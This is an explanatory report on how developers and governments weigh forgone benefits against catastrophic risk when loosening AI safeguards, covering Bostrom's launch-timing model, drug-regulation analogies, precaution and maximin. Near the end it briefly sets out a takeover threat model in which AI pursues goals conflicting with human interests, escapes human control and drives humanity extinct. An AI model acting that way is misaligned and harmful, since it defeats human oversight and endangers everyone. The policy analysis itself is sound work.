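# Weighing forgone benefits against catastrophic risk when relaxing AI safeguards

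## What it means to relax an AI safeguard, and the two ways to be wrong

An AI safeguard is any measure that limits what an AI system does, who may use it, or when a developer builds or releases it. Safeguards exist to prevent harms ranging from computer break-ins and help with biological weapons to the loss of human control over systems more capable than people. They can also prevent good. A filter that blocks a terrorist's question about a virus may also block a nurse's, and if a model would have sped up medical research, a six-month delay leaves patients without the results for six months longer. Economists call the good that a looser safeguard would have allowed an opportunity cost, or forgone benefit. Developers and governments therefore repeatedly have to decide whether to leave a safeguard as it is or relax it, accepting more risk in return for more benefit. The decision is hardest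 when the harm would be an irreversible catastrophe.

### Five kinds of safeguard

A misuse filter screens requests to an AI model and blocks those that look dangerous. Relaxing the filter means letting more requests through. In August 2026 the US company Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on its model Claude Fable 5. The number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

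Restricted access limits a model to vetted users, and relaxing it means admitting more of them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it also offered Claude Mythos 5, a version with some filters lifted. Only a small group of organisations that defend computer networks and infrastructure could use Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to widen the group.

A release delay means that a developer holds back a finished model. Relaxing the delay means releasing the model sooner. Anthropic kept models of this class from the general public between April and June 2026 while it built stronger filters.

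A training pause comes before the model exists and ends when the developer starts or resumes training. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI paused training after a security breach, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

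Requiring legal approval moves the decision from the developer to the government. The government can relax this safeguard by granting permission, asking for less proof, or dropping the requirement. In June 2026, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. Two weeks later, the government approved renewed access for some US organisations, and it then lifted the controls (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Those controls were an emergency measure, but *Certified Safe* (2024) had already urged governments to consider a standing approval system for the most advanced models, similar to drug licensing.

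### The error table

Whoever decides whether to relax an AI safeguard does so without knowing whether relaxing it is safe. They can relax it or keep it, and relaxing it may be safe or unsafe, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Loosening is in fact safe | Loosening is in fact dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Loosen** | Correct: people get the benefit | Wrongful release: people suffer the harm |
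| **Hold** | Wrongful restriction: people lose the benefit | Correct: people escape the harm |

Wrongful release means allowing something that turns out to be harmful or useless, such as a bad drug. Wrongful restriction means blocking or delaying something that would have done good. In drug regulation, a Hoover Institution essay includes useful products that are refused, arrive late, or are wrongly pulled from the market. Similarly, getting an AI model to hospitals a year later than was safely possible is the same type of error as never getting it to them.

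Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, a study of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), point out that for a clinical trial of a given size, reducing the chance of one error increases the chance of the other. A regulator could eliminate the chance of approving a bad drug by rejecting every drug. Anthropic makes the same trade-off in its filters. It says it sets them to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin", so that fewer harmful ones get through.

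A larger trial can reduce both kinds of error at once, and so can a filter that separates the nurse from the terrorist more accurately. "Relaxing a safeguard" can therefore mean two different things. A developer may accept more risk to get more benefit, or it may remove a restriction that was protecting nobody. Anthropic presents its August change as mostly the second kind. It rewrote the filter's rules, retrained it, and checked that dangerous requests still generally triggered it. If that is right, the change reduced safety only a little. But gathering evidence takes time, and the safeguard usually stays in place meanwhile, so benefits continue to be lost while a developer waits for a better test.

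### Type I and Type II errors

Statisticians call the two mistakes Type I and Type II errors. A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data weigh strongly enough against it. In the standard definition, given in OpenStax's *Outcomes and the Type I and Type II Errors*, a Type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a Type II error is failing to reject a false one. The labels confuse people because either error can mean "too lax" or "too strict", depending on which claim is the null hypothesis.

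For drugs, Montazerhodjat and Lo take as the null hypothesis that the drug does not work and has side effects, so approving a bad drug is a Type I error and rejecting a good one is a Type II error. An exercise about licensing a nuclear reactor in MacEwan University's textbook chapter *Type I and Type II Errors* takes as the null hypothesis that the reactor is safe, so licensing a dangerous reactor is a Type II error. Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration’s Invisible Victims*, swaps the labels even for drugs, using "type I error" for the rejection or delay of a safe and effective drug. Anthropic uses "false positives" for harmless requests that its filter blocked, whereas a false positive in a drug trial is a useless drug that passed.

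The choice of starting claim matters because the people who design tests usually fix the Type I error rate first. In drug trials, according to Montazerhodjat and Lo, designers cap the chance of approving an ineffective drug, typically at 2.5%, and then recruit enough patients to keep the chance of rejecting an effective one to roughly 20%. The starting claim also determines who has to supply the proof. Weak evidence usually leaves that claim in place, so a small, sloppy trial will usually end in rejection for a drug presumed ineffective, while a small, sloppy inspection will usually end in a licence for a reactor presumed safe.

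From here on, this report uses the drug regulators' convention. The null hypothesis is that loosening the safeguard would be dangerous, so wrongful release is a Type I error and wrongful restriction is a Type II error.

### The break-even risk

How sure must a decision-maker be before loosening? The simplest answer compares expected values, meaning each outcome's size multiplied by its probability. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe that loosening adds, over and above whatever risk exists while the safeguard holds. Let *B* be the benefit if loosening is safe and *L* the loss if it is dangerous, both in the same unit, here lives. Count holding as zero. Loosening then gains *B* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *L* with probability *p*, so its expected value is

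(1 − *p*)*B* − *pL*

which equals *B* − *p*(*B* + *L*). That is positive only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. Below it, loosening does more good than harm on average, and above it more harm than good.

Suppose that loosening some safeguard would save 600,000 lives. That is about three and a half days of deaths worldwide, at the rate of about 170,000 a day given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026). Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive. The break-even added risk of catastrophe is then 600,000 divided by 8,000,600,000, or about 1 in 13,000. At an added risk of 1 in 1,000, loosening the safeguard would on average save just under 600,000 lives and cause 8 million deaths. At 1 in 100,000, it would save about the same number and cause 80,000 deaths.

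If the benefit stays the same but the catastrophe is replaced with an ordinary disaster that kills 10,000 people, the break-even risk becomes 600,000 divided by 610,000, or about 98%. Someone who was 90% sure that loosening the safeguard would cause the disaster should still loosen it, since the expected gain is 60,000 lives and the expected loss is 9,000. The harm from a bad drug is also bounded, though terrible for those who take it, which is a reason to be careful when applying lessons from drug approval to AI.

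Doctors have used the same arithmetic for decades. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer worked out how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat a patient who may not have it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, in *The threshold model revisited* (2018), write this threshold as 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), where *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and *H* is the net harm of treating a healthy one. The highest tolerable probability that the patient is healthy is one minus this threshold, or *B*/(*B* + *H*), which is the formula above with *H* as the loss.

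Two warnings from the medical version also apply to AI safeguards. The single threshold is for a doctor who has no further test to order. For cases where a test exists, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds, between which the doctor should test before deciding. A developer that can try a looser safeguard on a few users is often in that middle range. Djulbegovic and colleagues also stress that the formula works only if the probabilities and the outcomes are independent of each other. With AI they often change together. Anthropic tested its models on predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that helps in designing gene therapies but could also help in designing dangerous viruses. A model that gets better at this raises both *B* and *p*, so an analyst who updates only one of them will get the wrong answer.

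### What strains the formula

Four features of catastrophic AI risk make the formula harder to rely on: the stakes are lopsided, the harm is irreversible, nobody can measure its probability, and the benefits and harms fall on different people.

When the possible loss is thousands of times the benefit, the decision depends on differences in *p* too small for anyone to grasp intuitively. In the 8-billion-life example, one adviser might put the added risk at 1 in 10,000 and another at 1 in 20,000. Both would call catastrophe very unlikely, but by the formula the first should keep the safeguard and the second should relax it.

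That would matter less if anyone could measure *p*. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned, but there are no past AI catastrophes of this kind to count. Estimates of *p* therefore have to come from expert judgement, and experts can be badly wrong even about devices they built themselves. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, a 1954 US hydrogen bomb test whose designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. A similar error in *p*, by a factor of two and a half, would be enough to reverse either adviser's advice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raises a further difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues against treating AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, because the size of the risk depends on how developers train, test and guard their systems. On that view, each way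 of loosening a particular safeguard has its own *p*, and two developers who release similar models may face quite different values of it.

The comparison with drugs is weakest on irreversibility. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a critique of the agency, argues that wrongful release tends to correct itself, because a bad drug produces sick patients, complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews. Wrongful restriction lacks this correction, because the patients a missing drug would have saved rarely learn that it existed. The critique therefore concludes that wrongful restriction may be the more pernicious error. This argument depends on survivors who can notice the mistake and act on it. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave none, while a government or company that held a safeguard too long could still loosen it later. Waiting therefore has what economists call option value, the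 value of keeping a choice open, which the formula leaves out. Holding a safeguard is not fully reversible either, because loosening it later cannot bring back the people who died during the delay.

The formula also ignores whose lives are saved or lost, so saving 600,000 people and killing 600,000 others comes to zero. In practice, those who stand to gain and those who stand to lose judge the trade differently. Montazerhodjat and Lo give the example of patients dying of pancreatic cancer, who may worry less about an experimental drug's side effects than the shareholders who would pay for the lawsuits. With AI the gap can be wider, because a sick person may gain years of life from a faster release while people who never use the model share the risk. Weighting the harms is a partial fix. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply harm by how heavily the patient counts it relative to the disease.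 If a decision-maker counts each life lost to the catastrophe ten times as heavily as each life saved, the break-even risk in the first example drops from about 1 in 13,000 to about 1 in 133,000. This method doesn't determine what the weight should be, or whether *L* should include future people who would never be born.

### Three positions

People who accept the arithmetic still disagree about what to do, and their answers fall into three broad positions.

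- **Loosen.** Delay itself costs lives, so even a high risk of catastrophe can be worth accepting for the sake of people alive today, as Bostrom argues.
- **Hold.** Some losses are permanent and take everything with them, so safeguards should stay until the danger is shown to be very small, and some who think this way, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want a worldwide ban on advanced AI.
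- **Loosen in steps.** Developers should move forward only as fast as they learn to control the risk, a course close to the one that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recommends when he calls for slower gains in capability so that risk prevention can keep up.

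## The case for loosening safeguards because delay costs lives

People who want to loosen AI safeguards argue that keeping them in place can do harm, even if it looks cautious. Patients die every day of cancers that doctors found too late and of diseases that nobody can yet treat. If loosening a safeguard would make a treatment available sooner, then some of those patients will die because the safeguard was kept, though nobody can say which ones.

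Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at Texas Law, illustrates this with an invented case set in 2028. A startup in St. Louis has trained a model that detects pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. State law requires every "automated decision system" to pass a yearly bias audit by outside experts, but there are too few of them. While the startup waits, it loses its funding and its founders move to Singapore. Thousands of Americans die without a test that would have saved them, and their families don't know that the audit requirement was to blame.

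The argument assumes that a government should count the deaths it fails to prevent as well as the deaths it causes, as the break-even formula does. People ordinarily hold someone who causes a death more responsible than someone who fails to prevent one. When a patient dies of cancer, they blame the disease, not whoever slowed down the research. Advocates of loosening can accept this about individuals and still hold that a government should count both, because it answers for the results of its rules.

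The argument also depends on the factual premise that the safeguard is what keeps the patient from getting the treatment. Frazier stipulates this in his story. In real cases, a shortage of money, slow hospitals or unfinished medical trials may delay a product just as long.

### What the advocates would loosen

In US policy, this argument mostly comes up in disputes about laws, and less often in disputes about the filters and access limits that developers set for themselves. *Opportunity Cost of State and Local AI Regulation* (2025), Joshua Levine's paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, distinguishes a rule's short-run costs from its long-run costs. In the short run, the rule costs money to administer and reduces output, and in the long run, society loses the products that people would have built without it.

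Levine objects most to laws that regulate AI models themselves, and warns against requiring new approval whenever a developer alters a model or uses it for a new task. Colorado's law makes developers identify and reduce possible harms in advance. Levine prefers Utah's approach, which clarifies how existing law applies to AI and lets firms seek relief from particular regulations. He also recommends regulatory sandboxes, which let firms test a product with some protection from liability while officials look for gaps in the law.

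Levine cites Europe as evidence that caution is expensive. The seven largest US technology firms are together worth 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and US startups attracted 165% more venture capital in 2023. Levine calls the EU's habit of regulating before harms occur a key cause of this gap. But Europe and the United States also differ in capital markets, languages and existing industries, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap regulation caused.

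Other advocates would loosen different things. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, relies on judges rather than a new statute to adapt the common law, the rules courts have built up case by case. The International Center for Law & Economics wants Congress to override conflicting state laws on how developers design and train models, and wants future AI rules to have expiry dates. Huddleston (2026), also writing for Cato, answers fears of catastrophe in *No, AI Is Not About to End the World* by saying that there are better solutions than shutting down innovation.

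David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, would rely on product liability, under which a company pays the people its product has hurt. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that in September 2026 Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished, but to stop asking for an antitrust exemption and for an approval process that would supersede liability. He therefore does not object to a developer pausing its own training, only to making legal approval a condition of release.

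Liability works well for harms like a missed tumour. The company can release its product at once, and the prospect of lawsuits gives it a reason to be careful. Liability offers much less protection against a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and nobody could sue if everyone died. Most of the other proposals also work better for products with limited harms, such as cancer detectors, than for systems that could kill everyone.

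### Surgery and the 97% threshold

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers the harder case of AI far more capable than people, which Bostrom grants might kill everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient may live for some months, with a small daily risk of a fatal attack that adds up. Surgery carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but if it works, the patient gains many years. Bostrom prefers this to the common comparison with Russian roulette because a player who refuses to pull the trigger is safe, whereas some 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

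He asks only what would be best for people alive now, a standpoint philosophers call the person-affecting view. The impersonal view also counts people who might be born later.

Bostrom's simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine reverses ageing and keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people could expect to live about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

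(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%.

This calculation applies the break-even formula to years of life per person. Success would add 1,360 years and failure would take away 40, so the break-even risk is 1,360 / (1,360 + 40), or 97%. This is far above the 1 in 13,000 in the earlier example because Bostrom assumes success would make everyone's remaining life 35 times as long.

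The general version allows for changes in the quality of life as well as its length. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁) / (*q*₁*m*₀)

Someone with a constant yearly risk *m* can expect to live another 1/*m* years, so in the example *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%.

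The threshold depends heavily on the assumed life extension. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or one third. One extra year for everyone would justify a risk of up to 1 in 41, and one extra month a risk of up to about 1 in 480. The 97% figure therefore doesn't apply to smaller decisions, such as whether to narrow a misuse filter, unless they would extend life as much.

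### How long to wait

A developer can delay a launch to give researchers time to make the system safer, but people die in the meantime. To find the best delay, Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk every year.

Suppose that launching today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Waiting a year reduces the risk to 18%, a gain of two percentage points. But if about 2.5% of people die during that year, each losing an 80% chance of the long life, the loss is also about two percentage points. The gain and loss nearly cancel out, and the best delay is only about eight months.

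Solving the model gives a general rule. If λ is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk (about 0.105 for a reduction of 10% a year), the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + λ)

If the risk is already below that level, waiting loses more than it gains. With no safety progress (λ = 0), the threshold is again 97%. With progress of 10% a year it is about 19%, and with 50% a year about 3%. Very slow progress favours launching early because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. Waits are longest in between, when each year of safety work still helps but the job takes many years.

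Bostrom then adds three assumptions, one on top of another. He first discounts each future year of life by 3% for every year that it lies ahead. At that rate, an expected 40 years are worth about 18 years today and an expected 1,400 years only about 33, so the long life is worth less than twice the ordinary one. The threshold for launching now rather than never drops from 97% to about 44%. Next, he supposes that life after the launch is twice as good, which raises the threshold to about 72%.

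Finally, he lets each extra year count for less than the one before. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, which suggests they value the thousandth year less than the tenth. The table shows the best delay when launching today carries a 50% risk.

| Yearly reduction in risk | No discounting | 3% discount rate | Also twice the quality of life | Also diminishing value of extra years |
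|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never launch | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

The extra assumptions hardly change the best time to launch when safety work is fast, but when it is slow they can determine whether it is better to launch at once or wait for decades. A moderate delay can also leave a lot of risk. In the last column, where risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch comes when the chance of killing everyone is still 20.6%.

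The model also overstates the harm of short delays. Its constant annual death rate of 1 in 40 would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year among 8 billion people. The actual number, at 170,000 a day, is about 62 million, because most people alive today will die decades from now. At the actual death rate, waiting a year in the 20% example would lose about 0.6 percentage points and gain two, so the best delay would be much longer than eight months.

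### Fast development, then a short pause

Bostrom expects safety work to speed up once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, rather than continue at the constant pace assumed so far. He doesn't define AGI precisely, but the term usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Until it exists, researchers can only study weaker systems and guess which safety methods will carry over. Afterwards, they can study the real system directly and use it to help with the research. He expects this burst of progress to fade because researchers will solve the easiest problems first.

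In his base scenario, safety work reduces the risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months after AGI arrives, then 25% a year for a year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk roughly halves in the first 16 months. If the risk on arrival is 5%, the best pause before launch lasts 3.6 months. At 20% or 50% it lasts 1.3 years, and at 80% it lasts 6.3 years.

Each of these pauses ends exactly when Bostrom assumes that safety work will slow down. The case for a short pause therefore depends on that schedule, which he supports with plausible reasons but no measurements. If safety work stayed fast for three years instead of one, a longer pause would be worthwhile.

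Bostrom also considers what happens if people can hurry the arrival of AGI. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk today is 20%, and safety work reduces it by only 5% a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is then to skip the five-year wait and pause for 1.3 years once AGI exists, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For safeguards, this means loosening pauses on training now but keeping a delay before release.

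Someone who fixes the length of the pause in advance can't use what researchers learn during it. Bostrom therefore adds safety tests to the model. The decision-maker first treats seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the decision-maker updates the estimate after each result. The decision-maker launches early after repeated passes and later after repeated failures.

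In the base scenario, tests lengthen the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lower the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If safety work stays somewhat faster in the later years, tests shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raise the risk. The decision-maker does better on average in both cases, but Bostrom points out that this is true only if the people in charge are willing to let the results change their decision.

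Bostrom's remaining reasons for keeping the pause short and late are practical. A pause that comes too early could look pointless and make people less willing to pause again when it matters. Work might move to less careful companies or countries, or into military programmes that the rules exempt. If computer hardware kept improving during the pause, AI might leap ahead dangerously when the pause ended. He is most comfortable with a leading developer using its lead to pause, because that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He puts current leads at a few months at most. A worldwide ban worries him more, since it could become permanent. He doesn't estimate how likely any of these outcomes is.

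### Benefits lost and benefits postponed

Almost all of the benefit in these calculations comes from medicine that doesn't exist yet. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would quickly reduce death rates, because new treatments have to go through extensive clinical trials and then need more time to reach enough people around the world. Yet in his timing model, death rates drop as soon as superintelligence launches.

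Bostrom's conclusion depends less on how quickly treatments arrive than on whether rejuvenation works at all. A superintelligence might design an anti-ageing drug quickly, but researchers would still have to wait to see whether people who took it stayed healthy for longer. If treatments arrived ten years after a successful launch, about 22% of people would die before getting them, at the model's death rate. The threshold for launching now rather than never would still fall only from 97% to 96%, because the survivors would each gain more than a thousand years. With a 3% discount rate, it would fall further, from 44% to about 31%.

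Trials matter more in ordinary decisions about safeguards. If a safeguard delays the discovery of a drug by a month and the trials take just as long, patients get the drug a month late. But if there are already more promising drugs than hospitals can test, finding another one sooner may save nobody. A government troubled by the daily death toll could also speed up the trials, where a mistake would hurt patients but could not kill everyone.

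Medical progress from other sources would reduce the number of lives lost by waiting. Bostrom supposes that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years, without AGI. They could then spend 50 years on safety work with no more risk of dying in that time than they now face in ten years. In his base scenario, if the risk of launching is 50% when AGI arrives and the death rate falls at that point to 1 in 1,400 a year, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. At a lower discount rate, it grows to almost 15 years. Such medicine might come from specialised AI, so a developer could loosen the safeguards on medical tools and thereby strengthen the case for keeping those on superintelligence.

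The harm from a delay also depends on whether it destroys a benefit or only postpones it. A delayed cancer cure is lost for good to a patient who dies the year before it arrives, but not to someone who falls ill the year after. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it, so he counts the entire benefit as lost, but a one-year delay would lose far less. About 62 million people would die during that year, fewer than 1% of those alive, and some of them would have died even if the launch had gone well. Everyone else would wait a year longer for whatever improvements superintelligence brings.

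Developers can also pause work on new models without withdrawing the ones people already use. A column in Semafor argues that, with enough data centres, today's AI could drive years of innovation and economic growth even if development of more advanced models stopped now. It discusses Plan A, a proposal that includes a pause of a couple of years. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo defends the idea by saying that people must avoid AI's risks to enjoy its benefits.

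Some postponements become permanent. Frazier's startup leaves the country, and its American patients may never get the test. Bostrom describes a similar danger for humanity. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may always prefer to wait a few more decades, and by the time they are old, a new group with the same preference will have replaced them.

### Whose interests count

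Old people gain more from an early launch than young people do. Suppose that superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with eight years left would improve their life expectancy by accepting any risk below 71%, while someone with 60 years left would improve theirs only if the risk were below 25%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict, and thinks that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour launching sooner, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often can't wait.

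Bostrom accepts that the best launch date would be significantly later if people who reach about 70 have already had a full life and gain little from living longer, because an early launch would then mostly endanger the young. But he rejects that premise. He suggests that extra years in old age seem less valuable today mainly because so many old people are ill or lonely. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health.

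In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that these calculations replace what people want with what Bostrom thinks would be good for them. He agrees that a well-controlled superintelligence could probably extend life enormously. But he thinks ordinary people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a life of 1,000 years. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to give informed consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent at all.

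Consent matters especially for the surgery analogy because a heart patient chooses the operation and risks only their own life. When another critic, Jan Kulveit, made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that analysing a patient's options can help the patient choose, and that the same analysis is useful for AI regardless of who should make the decision. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give a developer the right to act on the result for everyone else.

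Bostrom also denies that 97% is a risk society should accept. It is only the highest risk at which launching raises life expectancy under the simplest model's assumptions, and in the paper he disclaims support for any particular policy. He told critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered, though he said it may be one part of a better view. Häggström calls the paper's stated focus on existing people a kind of deniability clause, and says Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis while leaving future generations for later work.

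Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, which changes the answer. In the model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 97% of people. But in the second case, 240 million people would survive and could have descendants. Anyone who finds the first case worse for that reason cares about more than people alive today. One reader added that, by the model's reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on a slim hope of immortality.

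Bostrom replied that governments pay little attention to people who might live thousands of years from now, and spend far more on current citizens than on storing nuclear waste or preventing climate change. The reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct. If everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life, nearly any politician would still call it a catastrophe. Bostrom's earlier work supports the reader, since he argued in 2003 that if future people count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction.

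## The case for holding safeguards because some losses are permanent

Bostrom argued in 2003 that humanity should put safety before speed in settling space, even though the potential lives lost through delay seem like an overwhelming reason to hurry. The Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that contains our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, more than 10 trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay.

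Bostrom's reason is that any realistic delay is tiny compared with the future. Suppose a surviving civilisation would flourish for a billion years, with every year worth the same. Starting a year late loses a billionth of the total, whereas extinction loses all of it. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point therefore gains a hundredth of the future, or 10 million years. Galaxies last for billions of years, so he says the reduction is worth a delay of over 10 million years.

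By the same comparison, someone who could bring the good future forward by a year should accept at most about a one-in-a-billion added risk of extinction. If only living people count, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's later model was as high as 97%, but that figure assumes the alternative is never launching at all.

### Who counts, and whether waiting is safe

The figure of 10 million years depends on valuing welfare in the distant future as much as welfare today. Suppose a delay would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 81%. An analyst who discounts future welfare by 3% a year should accept the delay only if it lasts less than about five months. But that discount rate is hard to defend for lives, since it makes one death today as bad as 19 deaths a century from now.

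The figure also holds only if humanity can wait safely. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, and that safe AI would remove them. The same rise from 80% to 81% then justifies a delay of only about 12 years, because after that the added risk from the other dangers outweighs the gain. Bostrom's rule is to minimise total existential risk, which is the risk of anything that would wipe out Earth's intelligent life or permanently ruin its prospects. A pause on AI satisfies the rule only if it lowers that total.

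The argument is much weaker on a person-affecting view. Bostrom wrote that if nobody alive today will reach the distant future, sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. He called that a large disaster, but of the same order as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would not automatically take priority over everything else. If living people have some chance of reaching that future, they gain from both speed and safety and have to balance the two, as Bostrom does in his 2026 model.

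Partial concern for future people is enough to restore much of the original argument. If each future person counted for only a millionth as much as someone alive now, the 10²³ people who could live around those stars at one time would still outweigh today's population by more than ten million to one. A sceptic would have to be extremely confident that no one will ever settle those stars to offset a ratio that large.

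Anyone who accepts this argument should keep training pauses and release delays for systems that might escape human control, as long as the extra time makes those systems safer. They should also keep filters that block help with weapons capable of ending civilisation. The argument does not justify bias audits for cancer detectors or filters against ordinary fraud. Even a disaster that killed 10,000 people would leave humanity's long-term future intact, so the case for preventing it has to be based on the deaths it would cause.

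### Weak and strong precaution

Bostrom's comparison requires some estimate of how much a delay reduces the risk. Precautionary principles are meant for decision-makers who have no reliable estimate. Many supporters adopted them after seeing officials ignore early warnings about harms that prompt action could have prevented, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*.

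The best-known weak version is in the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A government following this rule must still compare a measure's benefits with its costs, but it can't dismiss the measure just because scientists are unsure. Under a strong version, the government must restrict an activity until its promoters prove it safe, whatever the restriction costs.

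In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Druzin, Boute and Ramsden argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They base this duty on the human right to life combined with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. They point out that the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI treaty do not directly address that risk. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the precautionary principle's exact legal content. Even if states have this duty, it doesn't determine which safeguard a state should choose or how much benefit the state should give up.

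### Can precaution forbid both acting and not acting?

Critics object that precaution contradicts itself, because safeguards create risks too. Keeping a filter might delay a medicine, and removing it might help someone build a weapon. If a government had to avoid every uncertain harm, it could neither keep the filter nor remove it.

The objection refutes a strong principle that covers every possible harm. The Rio version withstands it, because a measure that causes more harm than it prevents is not cost-effective. A strong principle can also withstand it if the principle applies only to catastrophes. The government then compares the worst outcome of each choice, and delaying a medicine, however harmful, is a smaller loss than extinction.

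But sometimes both choices could end in extinction. A safeguard might block research on vaccines that would have stopped a pandemic capable of killing everyone, or a careful developer might pause and a careless one take the lead. In those cases the worst outcomes are equally bad, so the decision depends on which is more likely, although the principle was supposed to work without that information.

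### When to plan for the worst case

The formal rule behind this kind of precaution is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general, because it is likely to leave people worse off, but he makes exceptions for four situations. In two of them, expected value already supports eliminating the worst case, either because that case is fairly likely or because it is so bad that even a low probability matters. The other two are fat tails, where very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones, and Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

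Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes up that last case. He starts from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin most plausible when three conditions hold together:

- The chooser can't assign reliable probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

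An example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner shows the appeal of caution. With one option, you either get $100 or get shot. With the other, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 is a poor reason to risk being shot.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) argues that AI is a prime example of a technology that calls for maximin. He says a survey found that most AI experts put the probability of human extinction or something equivalent at 10% or more. He argues that policymakers need not wait for a precise figure, because they have long acted on uncertain risks from pandemics and climate change.

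Tokson also replies to critics who regard such estimates as guesswork. He would estimate separately how likely researchers are to build AI more capable than people, how likely it is to pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and how likely it is then to drive humanity extinct. Multiplying the three gives the overall risk, as long as each estimate assumes the earlier steps have happened. He argues that each step has precedents, such as AI systems that already behave in ways their makers did not intend and species that died out after people or invasive animals arrived.

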